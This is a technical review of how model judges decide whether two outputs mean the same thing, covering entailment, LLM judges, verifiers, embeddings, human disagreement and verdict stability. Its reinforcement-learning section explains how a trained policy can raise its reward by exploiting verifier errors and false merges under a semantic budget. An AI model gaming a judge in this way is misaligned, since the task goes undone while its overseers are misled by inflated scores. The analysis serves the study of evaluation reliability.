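# Reliability and gameability of model judges that decide semantic equivalence

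## Why outputs are grouped by meaning, and what a judge can get wrong

Two texts are semantically equivalent when they mean the same thing in a given context and for a stated purpose. A large language model that answers the same question twice will often give one answer in two wordings. Many methods for measuring how uncertain a model is, how varied its answers are, or how far training has changed it therefore group its outputs by meaning and count by group. A second model, called an equivalence judge, does the grouping by deciding whether two texts are equivalent. The judge may be an entailment classifier, which labels whether one text implies another, or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to give the verdict.

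A judge is needed because language models assign probabilities to exact texts rather than to meanings. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but they are different token sequences. The model gives each its own probability, and those two probabilities don't show that the answers are equivalent. Any measure over exact texts therefore counts rewording as a difference even when the meaning is the same. The Paris example comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with "10 cents"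 and "$0.10".

### Meaning classes and coarse-graining

In mathematics, an equivalence relation is reflexive (every text is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A) and transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C). Such a relation divides a set of texts into groups, with every text in exactly one group. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start by treating meanings as a partition of the set of possible replies to a prompt, with a function that assigns each reply its one meaning.

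A meaning class is a group of outputs built from a judge's verdicts about which ones mean the same thing, so it may not be a true equivalence class. The judge compares outputs in pairs, and it can judge A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C while rejecting A and C as equivalent. The classes then depend on the algorithm that combines the pairwise verdicts.

Judgments of equivalence also depend on context. The usual test is bidirectional entailment, which counts two texts as equivalent when each implies the other. Farquhar and colleagues point out that "Paris" by itself implies nothing, since it is not a statement. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it implies "The capital of France is Paris", so their judge sees the question along with the two answers.

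Coarse-graining replaces the distribution over exact texts with one over meaning classes by adding the probabilities of the texts in each class. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.2. If the judge groups the first two, the coarse-grained distribution is 0.8 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon. This discards the wording and keeps whatever the judge treats as meaning. As Liang and colleagues observe, the result is therefore only as faithful as the judge's equivalence relation.

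In some settings, no judge is needed to group outputs. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) studies agents whose outputs a program, the decoder, turns into actions such as clicks or database queries. A JSON object and a function-call string can trigger the same query, and the probability of that query is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that decode to it. The decoder therefore determines exactly which outputs are equivalent. Free text has no decoder, so a model has to judge which outputs are equivalent, and it can make mistakes.

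### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For classes with probabilities p(c), it equals −Σ p(c) ln p(c), measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm is base 2. If a model gives two answers to a question, each half the time, the entropy is 0.69 nats (one bit), the maximum for two outcomes. It falls to 0.33 nats if the split is 90% to 10%, and to zero if the model always gives the same answer. In the Paris and Lyon example, the entropy is 1.03 nats over exact texts and 0.50 nats over meaning classes, and the difference is uncertainty about phrasing.

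Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, P, has moved from another, Q. It equals Σ P(c) ln [P(c)/Q(c)] and is zero only when the two are identical. If a model's base distribution, before any optimization, puts 50% on each of two answers, and training moves this to 90% and 10%, the divergence of the trained distribution from the base is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. The order matters because the first distribution supplies the weights. Swapping the two distributions in this example gives 0.51 nats. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports both directions when it compares a trained model with its base. It weights the trained model's texts by the trained model's probabilities, and the base model's texts by the base model's probabilities.

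Token-level divergence is this quantity over exact texts, and semantic divergence is the same quantity over meaning classes. Token-level divergence can be positive even when semantic divergence is zero. Suppose training changes the probabilities of the three answers above from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The model now answers "It's Paris" more often than "Paris", and "Lyon" as often as before. The token-level divergence is 0.43 nats, but the semantic divergence is zero because the two Paris answers still have a total probability of 0.8.

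### What the classes are for

The best-known use of grouping answers by meaning is semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's answers over meaning classes. It is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one try and a wrong one on the next. The method samples several answers (ten in the main experiments), groups them, and treats high entropy over the groups as a warning of confabulation.

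Diversity scores count classes without weighting them. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) samples ten answers to an open-ended request and counts how many are distinct. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers.

Answer grading compares a response with a reference answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 datasets, uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model receives the task, the reference answers and the response, and labels the response correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Liang and colleagues note that some papers grade by exact match and others by equivalence of meaning, and that the field compares the results as if they measured the same thing.

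The fourth use is to limit how far an optimized model may drift. Training methods commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes the objective in this form and shows that the divergence over whole texts is a sum of expected token-by-token divergences. The penalty therefore applies to every change of wording. A semantic divergence budget would cap the divergence over meaning classes without penalizing rewording. Mu and colleagues already use a penalty of this kind over their agents' actions, where the decoder makes the classes exact.

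Semantic entropy has the longest record, so it gives the clearest evidence of how well grouping works in practice. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over exact texts across 30 combinations of task and model. This gap is the historical case for grouping by meaning, but it comes from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, which are now several generations old.

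Later figures are more mixed. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested small open models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B and found values from about 0.65 on medical questions to 0.88 on trivia. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven datasets and found values between 0.48 and 0.62, which is close to guessing on several of them. Its version groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical vectors that represent a text), without an entailment test, so the result does not transfer directly to other judges. Semantic entropy is still a standard baseline, and Li and colleagues include it among their 16 detectors.

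### False merges and false splits

A judge can make a false merge, which puts two texts that differ in a way that matters into one meaning class, or a false split, which puts two texts with the same meaning into different classes. How much harm these errors do depends on what the classes are used for.

| Use | Effect of a false merge | Effect of a false split |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy too low; arbitrary answers pass as reliable | Entropy too high; sound answers raise an alarm |
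| Diversity score | Real variety goes uncounted | Paraphrases count as variety |
| Answer grading | A wrong answer passes | A right answer fails |
| Semantic divergence budget | Real drift costs nothing | Harmless rewording uses up the budget |

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes how both errors affect a simple confidence score, the share of a model's samples that fall in the same class as a given answer. The paper uses sixteen samples per question. If twelve of them give the same answer, its confidence should be 0.75. A judge that splits those twelve into classes of eight and four lowers the top score to 0.5, while one that merges the other four samples into the class raises it to 1.

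Farquhar and colleagues give a real case of a false split. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes replied "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so bidirectional entailment separates the two answers, and the entropy was high even though the model had been consistent. Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose, since the answers are equivalent for someone who wants only the year but not for someone filling in a legal form.

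A model judge's verdict on whether two outputs are equivalent can be right or wrong only relative to a purpose. Zhang and colleagues include a purpose in their definition, counting two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are therefore equivalent, which is reasonable for a reader who wants fresh ideas. Ignoring differences in names would be a serious mistake when comparing summaries of a court case, where the names are essential.

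False merges are harder to notice because they produce agreement, which looks like a good sign. When all the sampled answers fall into a single class, the entropy is zero. Pawar and colleagues found that this happened for 39% to 99% of the questions on which the model hallucinated, depending on the dataset.

Two different things can cause this. The model may repeat one wrong answer every time, in which case the grouping is correct and semantic entropy cannot help (a limit that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge). Or the answers may differ in a detail that the grouping misses. Some results from Pawar and colleagues suggest that the second cause plays a part. On synthetic financial summaries, ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.49 for GPT-5.4, while a graded variant, which uses the same similarities without sorting answers into classes, scored 0.75. On handwritten cheques, where one misread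 digit changes the amount and hardly anything else in the answer, the scores were 0.50 and 0.77. So the samples contained a useful signal that was lost when the answers were sorted into classes. But a graded measure also responds to differences in wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that signal came from meaning.

### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, samples a response to a prompt, and a reward function scores it. An update to the model's parameters then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the process repeats with new samples from the updated model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a version in which an automatic verifier, such as a comparison with a known solution or a set of tests for code, gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for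 rejection. Training therefore maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts. An equivalence judge can serve as the verifier, accepting responses that it classifies as equivalent to a reference, or it can be separate from the reward and define the classes for a budget.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the intended task. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how models trained on automatic checks can gain reward through flaws in those checks without getting better at the task. A typical example is code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they don't cover.

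Moya and colleagues split the acceptance rate into correct responses and accepted errors. The reward depends only on their sum, so it can rise while correctness falls. If a policy starts with 50% correct responses and 10% accepted errors and ends with 40% of each, its reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8 even though it gives fewer correct responses. They also identify a feedback effect. Accepted errors influence the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so, other things equal, a larger share pushes the policy more strongly towards producing more of them.

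An equivalence judge raises two separate questions. The first is whether its verdicts are stable, meaning they stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, and valid, meaning they match what competent people would say for the purpose at hand. The second is whether an optimizer could exploit the remaining errors, particularly if it is limited only in how far it can shift probability between the classes the judge draws.

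A judge that is reliable on ordinary outputs can still be gamed. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that 8% of 200 audited merges were clearly wrong, but nobody had optimized the audited outputs against the judge. If a false merge puts a high-reward text in the same class as an ordinary one, an optimizer under a semantic budget can move probability from the ordinary text to the high-reward one without using any of the budget. Because training changes which outputs occur, an error that was rare in the audit can become common in the trained model.

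## How entailment classifiers and language models decide that two texts are equivalent

The judge in the original work on semantic entropy uses bidirectional entailment. Later judges replace this test with a single question to a large model, a classifier trained on human verdicts, or a comparison against a known answer.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. The classifier computes a score for each label, converts the scores into probabilities, and returns the most probable label. A common choice is DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that people labelled for entailment.

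An entailment label depends on the order of the two texts. "She owns a poodle" entails "She owns a dog", but the label is neutral in the reverse order. Bidirectional entailment therefore needs two runs per pair, one in each order. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced this rule as the grouping step of semantic entropy, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls it "strict entailment".

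Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, put the question before each answer, join the two results with a separator, and run the entailment classifier. They then repeat this with the answers in the opposite order, and count the answers as equivalent only if both runs return "entailment".

The question gives a fragment such as "Paris" the context it needs, but that isn't enough for every kind of output. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used a general language model to group single words that continued an unfinished passage, because entailment classifiers are trained on complete sentences.

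### Prompting a general language model

A general language model can produce the same three labels from instructions alone. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and had it reply with one word indicating whether the first answer entails the second. As with the classifier, they ran this check in both directions, so only the source of the labels changed.

Tjandra and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and added worked examples to the prompt. The question in one example is which wife of Henry VIII had been married twice before she became queen. The answers "Anne Boleyn is the wife of Henry VIII" and "Anne Boleyn is the answer" get the label entailment, although the right answer is Catherine Parr. The judge compares the answers with each other and doesn't check whether they are correct, so two wrong answers can be equivalent. In another example, about whom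 Simple Simon met, one answer is "a pie-man" and the other is a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. The label from the short answer to the long one is neutral because the short answer doesn't mention the animals.

The choice of judge can change the results of a method that relies on it. Tjandra and colleagues trained a model to decline questions on which its semantic entropy was high, and scored it by its distance from a model that answers everything correctly, so lower is better. With sentence-length answers, the score was 0.364 when Llama grouped the answers by meaning and 0.411 when DeBERTa did. With answers of a few words, the scores were 0.428 with Llama and 0.427 with DeBERTa. Short answers vary less in wording, so a stronger judge probably helps less.

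The other way to use an LLM judge is to ask it directly whether two texts are equivalent, without testing entailment. To grade answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asked for a yes or no on whether the two answers meant the same in the context of the question. This takes one call instead of two, but the prompt doesn't define "the same", so the model applies whatever criterion it learned in training. The verdict may also depend on which answer comes first, whereas a test that always checks entailment in both directions gives the same verdict in either order, as long as the underlying labels are repeatable.

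### A classifier trained on human verdicts of equivalence

For open-ended requests, Zhang and colleagues dropped entailment and trained a classifier on the relation they wanted, which they call functional equivalence. They labelled 1,100 pairs of model outputs themselves, under guidelines that focused on whether the second text would give a user anything distinct. They fine-tuned a DeBERTa model on 1,000 of the pairs and kept 100 for testing. The classifier takes two outputs and returns a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or a no. (On the test pairs it matched the human label 79% of the time according to the main text, and 71% according to the appendix.)

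Functional equivalence and mutual entailment can each hold without the other. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the best car to buy in 2023, several replies recommended the same Toyota with different supporting text. A buyer who has read one of these replies gains little from another, but neither strictly entails the other if each gives reasons the other omits. Conversely, two explanations of a proof might have the same content, but a student could still benefit from seeing both if one is far easier to follow.

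Ready-made measures of text similarity didn't capture this notion. Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, all diverged from the human labels. The fine-tuned DeBERTa also beat fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. However, the labels reflect one team's idea of what a user wants, and a classifier trained on them has no setting for a user with different needs.

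### Verifiers that compare an answer with a reference

A verifier decides whether a response agrees with an answer known to be correct. *VerifyBench* (2025) defines it as a function of the question, the model's response and the reference answer that returns 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The verifier can take the whole response, or a separate step can first extract the final answer, such as the contents of the last box in a mathematical solution. Extraction simplifies the comparison but can introduce errors.

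The simplest verifiers are programs with hand-written rules for matching numbers and formulas. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that such rules may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different because the rules do not interpret units. They propose a hybrid verifier in which a language model re-examines only the responses that the rules reject.

Model-based verifiers differ in whether they write out reasoning before the verdict. The verifier prompt in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) requires an explanation first. It also tells the model to treat the reference as correct and compare only final answers, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning passes. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) uses a more detailed protocol for scientific questions. The model first decides whether the question needs an exact match or allows equivalent forms. It then checks the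 algebra step by step and, if still uncertain, tries both formulas on several numbers. The verifiers in *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) are trained on labelled answers from many models and return a judgment directly. Reasoning helps when establishing equivalence requires a calculation. However, Huang and colleagues found direct verifiers harder to fool, so reasoning may also introduce a weakness.

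Unlike the other judges, a verifier only checks whether a response matches the reference, so two unrelated wrong answers both score 0. To build meaning classes with a verifier, someone would have to use an arbitrary output as the reference, and prompts like those above tell the model to assume that the reference is correct.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts each text into a vector separately. Two vectors are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, and the texts count as equivalent if the cosine exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) criticises bidirectional entailment as over-sensitive and proposes embeddings instead. Embeddings also take little compute, since each text needs only one pass through the model, however many others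 it is compared with.

But similar texts aren't always equivalent. "The dose is 5 mg" and "The dose is 50 mg" share their topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings tend to be similar even though the doses differ. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't show that one text contains information missing from the other. No threshold below 1 guarantees consistent equivalence classes. If three vectors lie in a plane at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.94 and passes a threshold of 0.9, but the outer pair has a cosine of 0.77 and fails. The same problem occurs at higher thresholds with vectors that are closer together.

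### The question and the purpose

The same two answers can be equivalent for one question and different for another. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. These are different numbers in an exact computation, but a marker would accept either in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π. The judge therefore needs the question, and often the marking convention, to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

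Zhao and colleagues learned such conventions from a verifier's mistakes. They ran the verifier on 5,000 labelled examples, grouped its recurring errors, and wrote a rule for each group with supporting examples and counterexamples. They turned a rule into code only if it introduced no new errors on those examples, and put rules that needed judgment into a language model's prompt instead. People can then at least inspect the conventions, whereas in a fine-tuned verifier they stay inside the parameters.

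Experiments on a related task suggest that a judge's input matters a great deal. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three LLM judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, found errors in generated text with and without the source material. Balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of flawed and sound items judged correctly, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. Finding errors is not the same as deciding equivalence, but a judge that lacks the question is in a similar position, because even a more capable judge can't recover a distinction that its input doesn't contain.

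Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference answer helped judges on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, however, adding a correct reference summary alongside the source article undid most of the improvement from providing the article. An article has many acceptable summaries, so a difference from one of them isn't evidence of an error.

Ambiguous questions cause a related difficulty because good answers to them can fall into several meaning classes. Ilia and Aziz use the example "What is a date?", which could refer to a day, a fruit or a romantic meeting. A judge is right to separate these answers, but the resulting spread isn't a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Ilia and Aziz therefore estimate how much probability a model gives to adequate answers of any meaning. This estimate predicted errors better than semantic entropy did for the OPT models they tested,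 which are now old.

### Strict and loose rules

In the BSkyB case from the previous section, strict bidirectional entailment raises the entropy by separating answers that differ only in how much of the date they give. Farquhar and colleagues print three of the sampled answers, one with the year alone and two with the full date. The strict rule puts these three in two classes, with shares of 1/3 and 2/3 and an entropy of 0.64 nats, while merging the classes gives an entropy of zero. The reference answer contained only the year, and Farquhar and colleagues think the exact day was probably irrelevant in this case.

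The same paper uses a looser rule in a different experiment, on biographies, where two answers count as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. It does so because DeBERTa missed somewhat more entailments than the GPT models did, and requiring entailment in both directions made the problem worse.

Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, turn the loose rule into a number by taking the larger of DeBERTa's entailment scores in the two directions. If the full date entails the year with a score of 0.95 and the year entails the full date with 0.10, the pair gets 0.95. A strict rule behaves roughly like taking the smaller score, 0.10. The paper's example compares "Paris" with a long reply that names Paris, praises it and mentions two thousand years of history. Both answer the question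 about France's capital, but only the long reply entails the short one.

Kaur and colleagues then average these scores over all members of a class before adding a new answer to it. When GPT-4 did the grading, their method improved on standard semantic entropy by an average of less than one point out of 100 on a measure of how accurate the retained answers are as a system rejects the uncertain ones. They also changed the grouping algorithm, so the gain can't be credited to the loose rule alone.

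If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, so with perfect labels mutual entailment is an equivalence relation and sorts texts into non-overlapping classes. A loose rule, which requires entailment in only one direction, is not an equivalence relation even when every label is right. For example, "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" both entail "1998", so a loose rule matches each of them to the year, although the two dates contradict each other. Which answers are grouped together then depends on the order of comparison. A loose rule also ignores any extra claims in the longer text, so the long answer about Paris would match "Paris" even if its history were invented.

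The table gives the verdicts that an error-free judge would return under each criterion.

| Pair of outputs | Mutual entailment | One-way entailment, no contradiction | Functional equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1998" and "1 October 1998" | Different | Same | Depends on whether the user needs the day |
| "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" | Different | Different | Different |
| "Paris" and a long reply that adds history | Different | Same | Same for a user who wants only the name |
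| Two stories with one plot and different names | Different | Different | Same |

### When mutual entailment is not sameness of meaning

Strict bidirectional entailment can also count two texts as equivalent when their meanings differ, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "7 is a prime number" and "12 is divisible by 3" are both true in all circumstances. Neither can be true while the other is false, so each entails the other, but they are about different things. Attaching the question removes many such pairs in practice, because answers to one question tend to share a subject.

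A more common gap arises because annotators of the training data label entailment by what a reader would normally conclude, which is a weaker standard than logical proof. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a dataset of human labels. In one item, a man's hands cock a pair of pistols, and 94 of 100 people said it follows that he is preparing to fire, though he might be bluffing. A classifier trained on such labels may find entailment in both directions between texts that merely suggest each other.

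Entailment also concerns only what a text asserts. "He is poor but honest" and "He is poor and honest" are true in the same circumstances, but only the first hints that poor people tend to be dishonest. A courteous refusal and a contemptuous one may also assert the same thing. Ignoring tone is harmless if the classes are meant to detect wrong facts, but tone may need to be held fixed if they are meant to limit how far a model's behaviour drifts. The test has no clear meaning for poems and commands, because they assert nothing in the ordinary sense.

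Long passages are even harder to compare because they make many claims and may agree on only some of them. To avoid comparing whole biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split each one into single factual claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. They then sampled three new answers to every question and compared them with the original claim. Entailment works on texts this short, but the result depends on the questions, and they name badly aimed questions as the procedure's main source of error.

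### How far people disagree about entailment

All of these judges are ultimately checked against human judgments, and people often disagree about entailment. Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so the figures describe contested cases. With 100 labels, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. The changed pairs make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the MNLI one.

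The 100 later annotators still split evenly on some items. Fifty said that if a person is gliding under a huge parachute, it follows that the person is falling to safety, and 50 said it doesn't. Other items had a clear answer that the first five annotators had missed. Three of the five said that if a woman is wearing headphones, it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 later annotators called this neutral.

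*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern outside that selection. Five people labeled 225 SNLI pairs whose original label was neutral. All five agreed on 105 pairs, and one person dissented on another 68. The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6, averaging 5.39 on unanimous pairs and 4.67 on pairs that split three to two, so many of the people who disagreed were fairly sure of their answers. Riedler and colleagues interpret this as a sign of competing interpretations, and carelessness does seem an unlikely explanation.

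A simple filter cannot remove the difficult pairs either. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether words such as "not", "every" and "most" account for the disagreement on the 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs, and found that they explained only a few percent of its variation. One of the most divided items has "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" followed by "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful", and contains none of these three words. Of its 100 annotators, 25 labelled it entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

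Such disagreement limits the sense in which an equivalence judge can be called valid. Nie and colleagues had a second group label 200 pairs from each dataset, again with 100 labels per pair. The two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs. The second group's majority matched the original five-person majority on only 78% and 66%. On contested MNLI pairs, a judge that always agreed with the majority of 100 people would therefore be marked wrong about a third of the time if the answer key came from five annotators.

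Bidirectional entailment makes the problem worse because readers must accept the entailment in both directions. If 90% of readers accept one direction and 80% accept the other, then between 70% and 80% accept both. In the parachute case, at most half of readers could regard the two sentences as equivalent, however many accept the reverse direction. A judge must still return one verdict on such a pair, and neither verdict is a clear error, as confusing 5 mg with 50 mg would be.

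One response is to predict the spread of human opinion instead of a single label. A 2025 shared task scored systems on predicting how acceptable a group of annotators finds each entailment label, and *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) describes an entry that tied for first place. A judge with graded output could separate contested pairs from clear ones, which a yes-or-no verdict can't do. Anyone who claims that a yes-or-no judge is valid has to say for what purpose and whose verdicts count, and the claim is much stronger for pairs on which those people agree.

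The size of the problem for ordinary question answering is uncertain. The SNLI sentences describe photographs, and without a question it is often unclear how much a reader should infer from them. Two answers to "When was the service launched?" leave less room for interpretation. Summaries, advice and stories are more open to interpretation, and they are also the outputs for which no simple matching rule could replace the judge.

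## Whether verdicts are stable, and how pairs become classes

An equivalence judge should at least give the same verdict when given the same pair twice. Most published tests of stability have LLM judges score a text or pick the better of two, and only a few have them decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Even stable verdicts don't guarantee stable classes. The usual grouping algorithm assumes that verdicts are transitive, and when they aren't, it can build different classes from the same verdicts.

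### Why raw agreement can mislead

The simplest measure of stability is raw agreement, the share of items on which two runs or two raters give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their overall label proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two runs or raters.

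Correcting agreement for chance matters most when one label dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero. Equivalence verdicts can easily be this lopsided. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, almost all pairs of its answers are equivalent, and a judge that always replied "same" would look very reliable by raw agreement.

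*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 LLM judges with human labels. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, GPT-4o matched the label 67% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.31. Kappa is low here because coin-flipping would match about half the labels, so 67% is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

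On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement of about one third, since the labels are "first", "second" and "tie". That can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figure excludes items people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. At that chance level, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement over all items, so the judges probably disagree with people far more about ties than about clear winners. A tie is the closest a preference test comes to a verdict of "equivalent", although two equally good answers can say different things.

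### Repeated runs and swapped order

Language models normally sample their output at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with the same prompt and settings. In one task, the models labelled news summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their articles, which is close to asking whether the article entails the summary. Alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B, all below the customary threshold of 0.8. For preferences on MT-Bench, the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3 gave the same preference in all three runs on only 61% of the items.

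Turning off random sampling removes most of this variation. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that doing so lowered the judges' balanced accuracy on the summaries by at most 0.7 percentage points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Turning off sampling doesn't remove the underlying uncertainty, however. When a model is close to undecided on a pair, it still returns the same verdict every time, and the output doesn't show how close it was to returning the other one.

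Norman and colleagues ran all their judges at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and had 16 of them judge each item three to five times. Reliability across runs averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. These values are much higher than those in *Rating Roulette*, probably because of the temperature, though the judges also differ.

A repeatable judge isn't necessarily useful, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. In the same experiment, Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability of the 16 judges, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias, defined as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Its bias was 0.19, so one position won about 69% of the time even though each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

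Swapping the order of the two answers changed the median judge's preference in about 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of JudgeBench items. GPT-4o-mini changed its preference in 38% of JudgeBench items. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues had switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might behave differently in normal use.

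A model judging equivalence may change its verdict from "same" to "different" when the two texts trade places. This is the closest counterpart to position bias, which has no exact equivalent here because "same" favours neither text. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) reports a related test in which models compared the senses of the word "just" in 8,100 pairs of sentences. Swapping the sentences moved the average judgment by less than 0.04 for every model and by less than 0.016 for all but three. These averages rule out a large net shift, but they could hide individual changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A single direct question is open to this fault, whereas bidirectional entailment is not, so anyone who uses a direct question should ask it in both orders and count how often the verdict changes.

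### Reworded prompts and other judge models

An LLM judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took a range of judge prompts, wrote four paraphrases of each, and ran the originals and paraphrases on five models with almost no randomness. Most of the prompts asked for scores, but one is close to an equivalence judge. It asks the model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much of a text's information is shared with a reference.

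Five runs of the same prompt agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Ten human annotators given the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Across the five wordings of the information-overlap prompt, kappa was 0.54 for GPT-4o, 0.51 for Kimi-K2.5, 0.36 for Llama 3.3, 0.32 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.23 for Qwen3-VL. Prompts that grade an answer against a known correct one averaged somewhat higher, at 0.47, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.85.

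These numbers may overstate the problem for a yes-or-no judge. Fleiss' kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a full disagreement, so small shifts along the scale pull it down. But kappa averaged only 0.26 to 0.39 on yes-or-no questions about dialogue quality in the same experiment. Some of the disagreement could also be a correct response to a slightly different instruction, since the paraphrases weren't perfect. People who rated whether two versions asked for the same task gave them an average of 76 out of 100.

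Subasic and colleagues found almost no relation between the similarity of two prompts, measured with embeddings, and the agreement of the verdicts they produced (a correlation of −0.11). A developer therefore can't tell from this similarity whether a rewording is safe, and has to test it on actual pairs.

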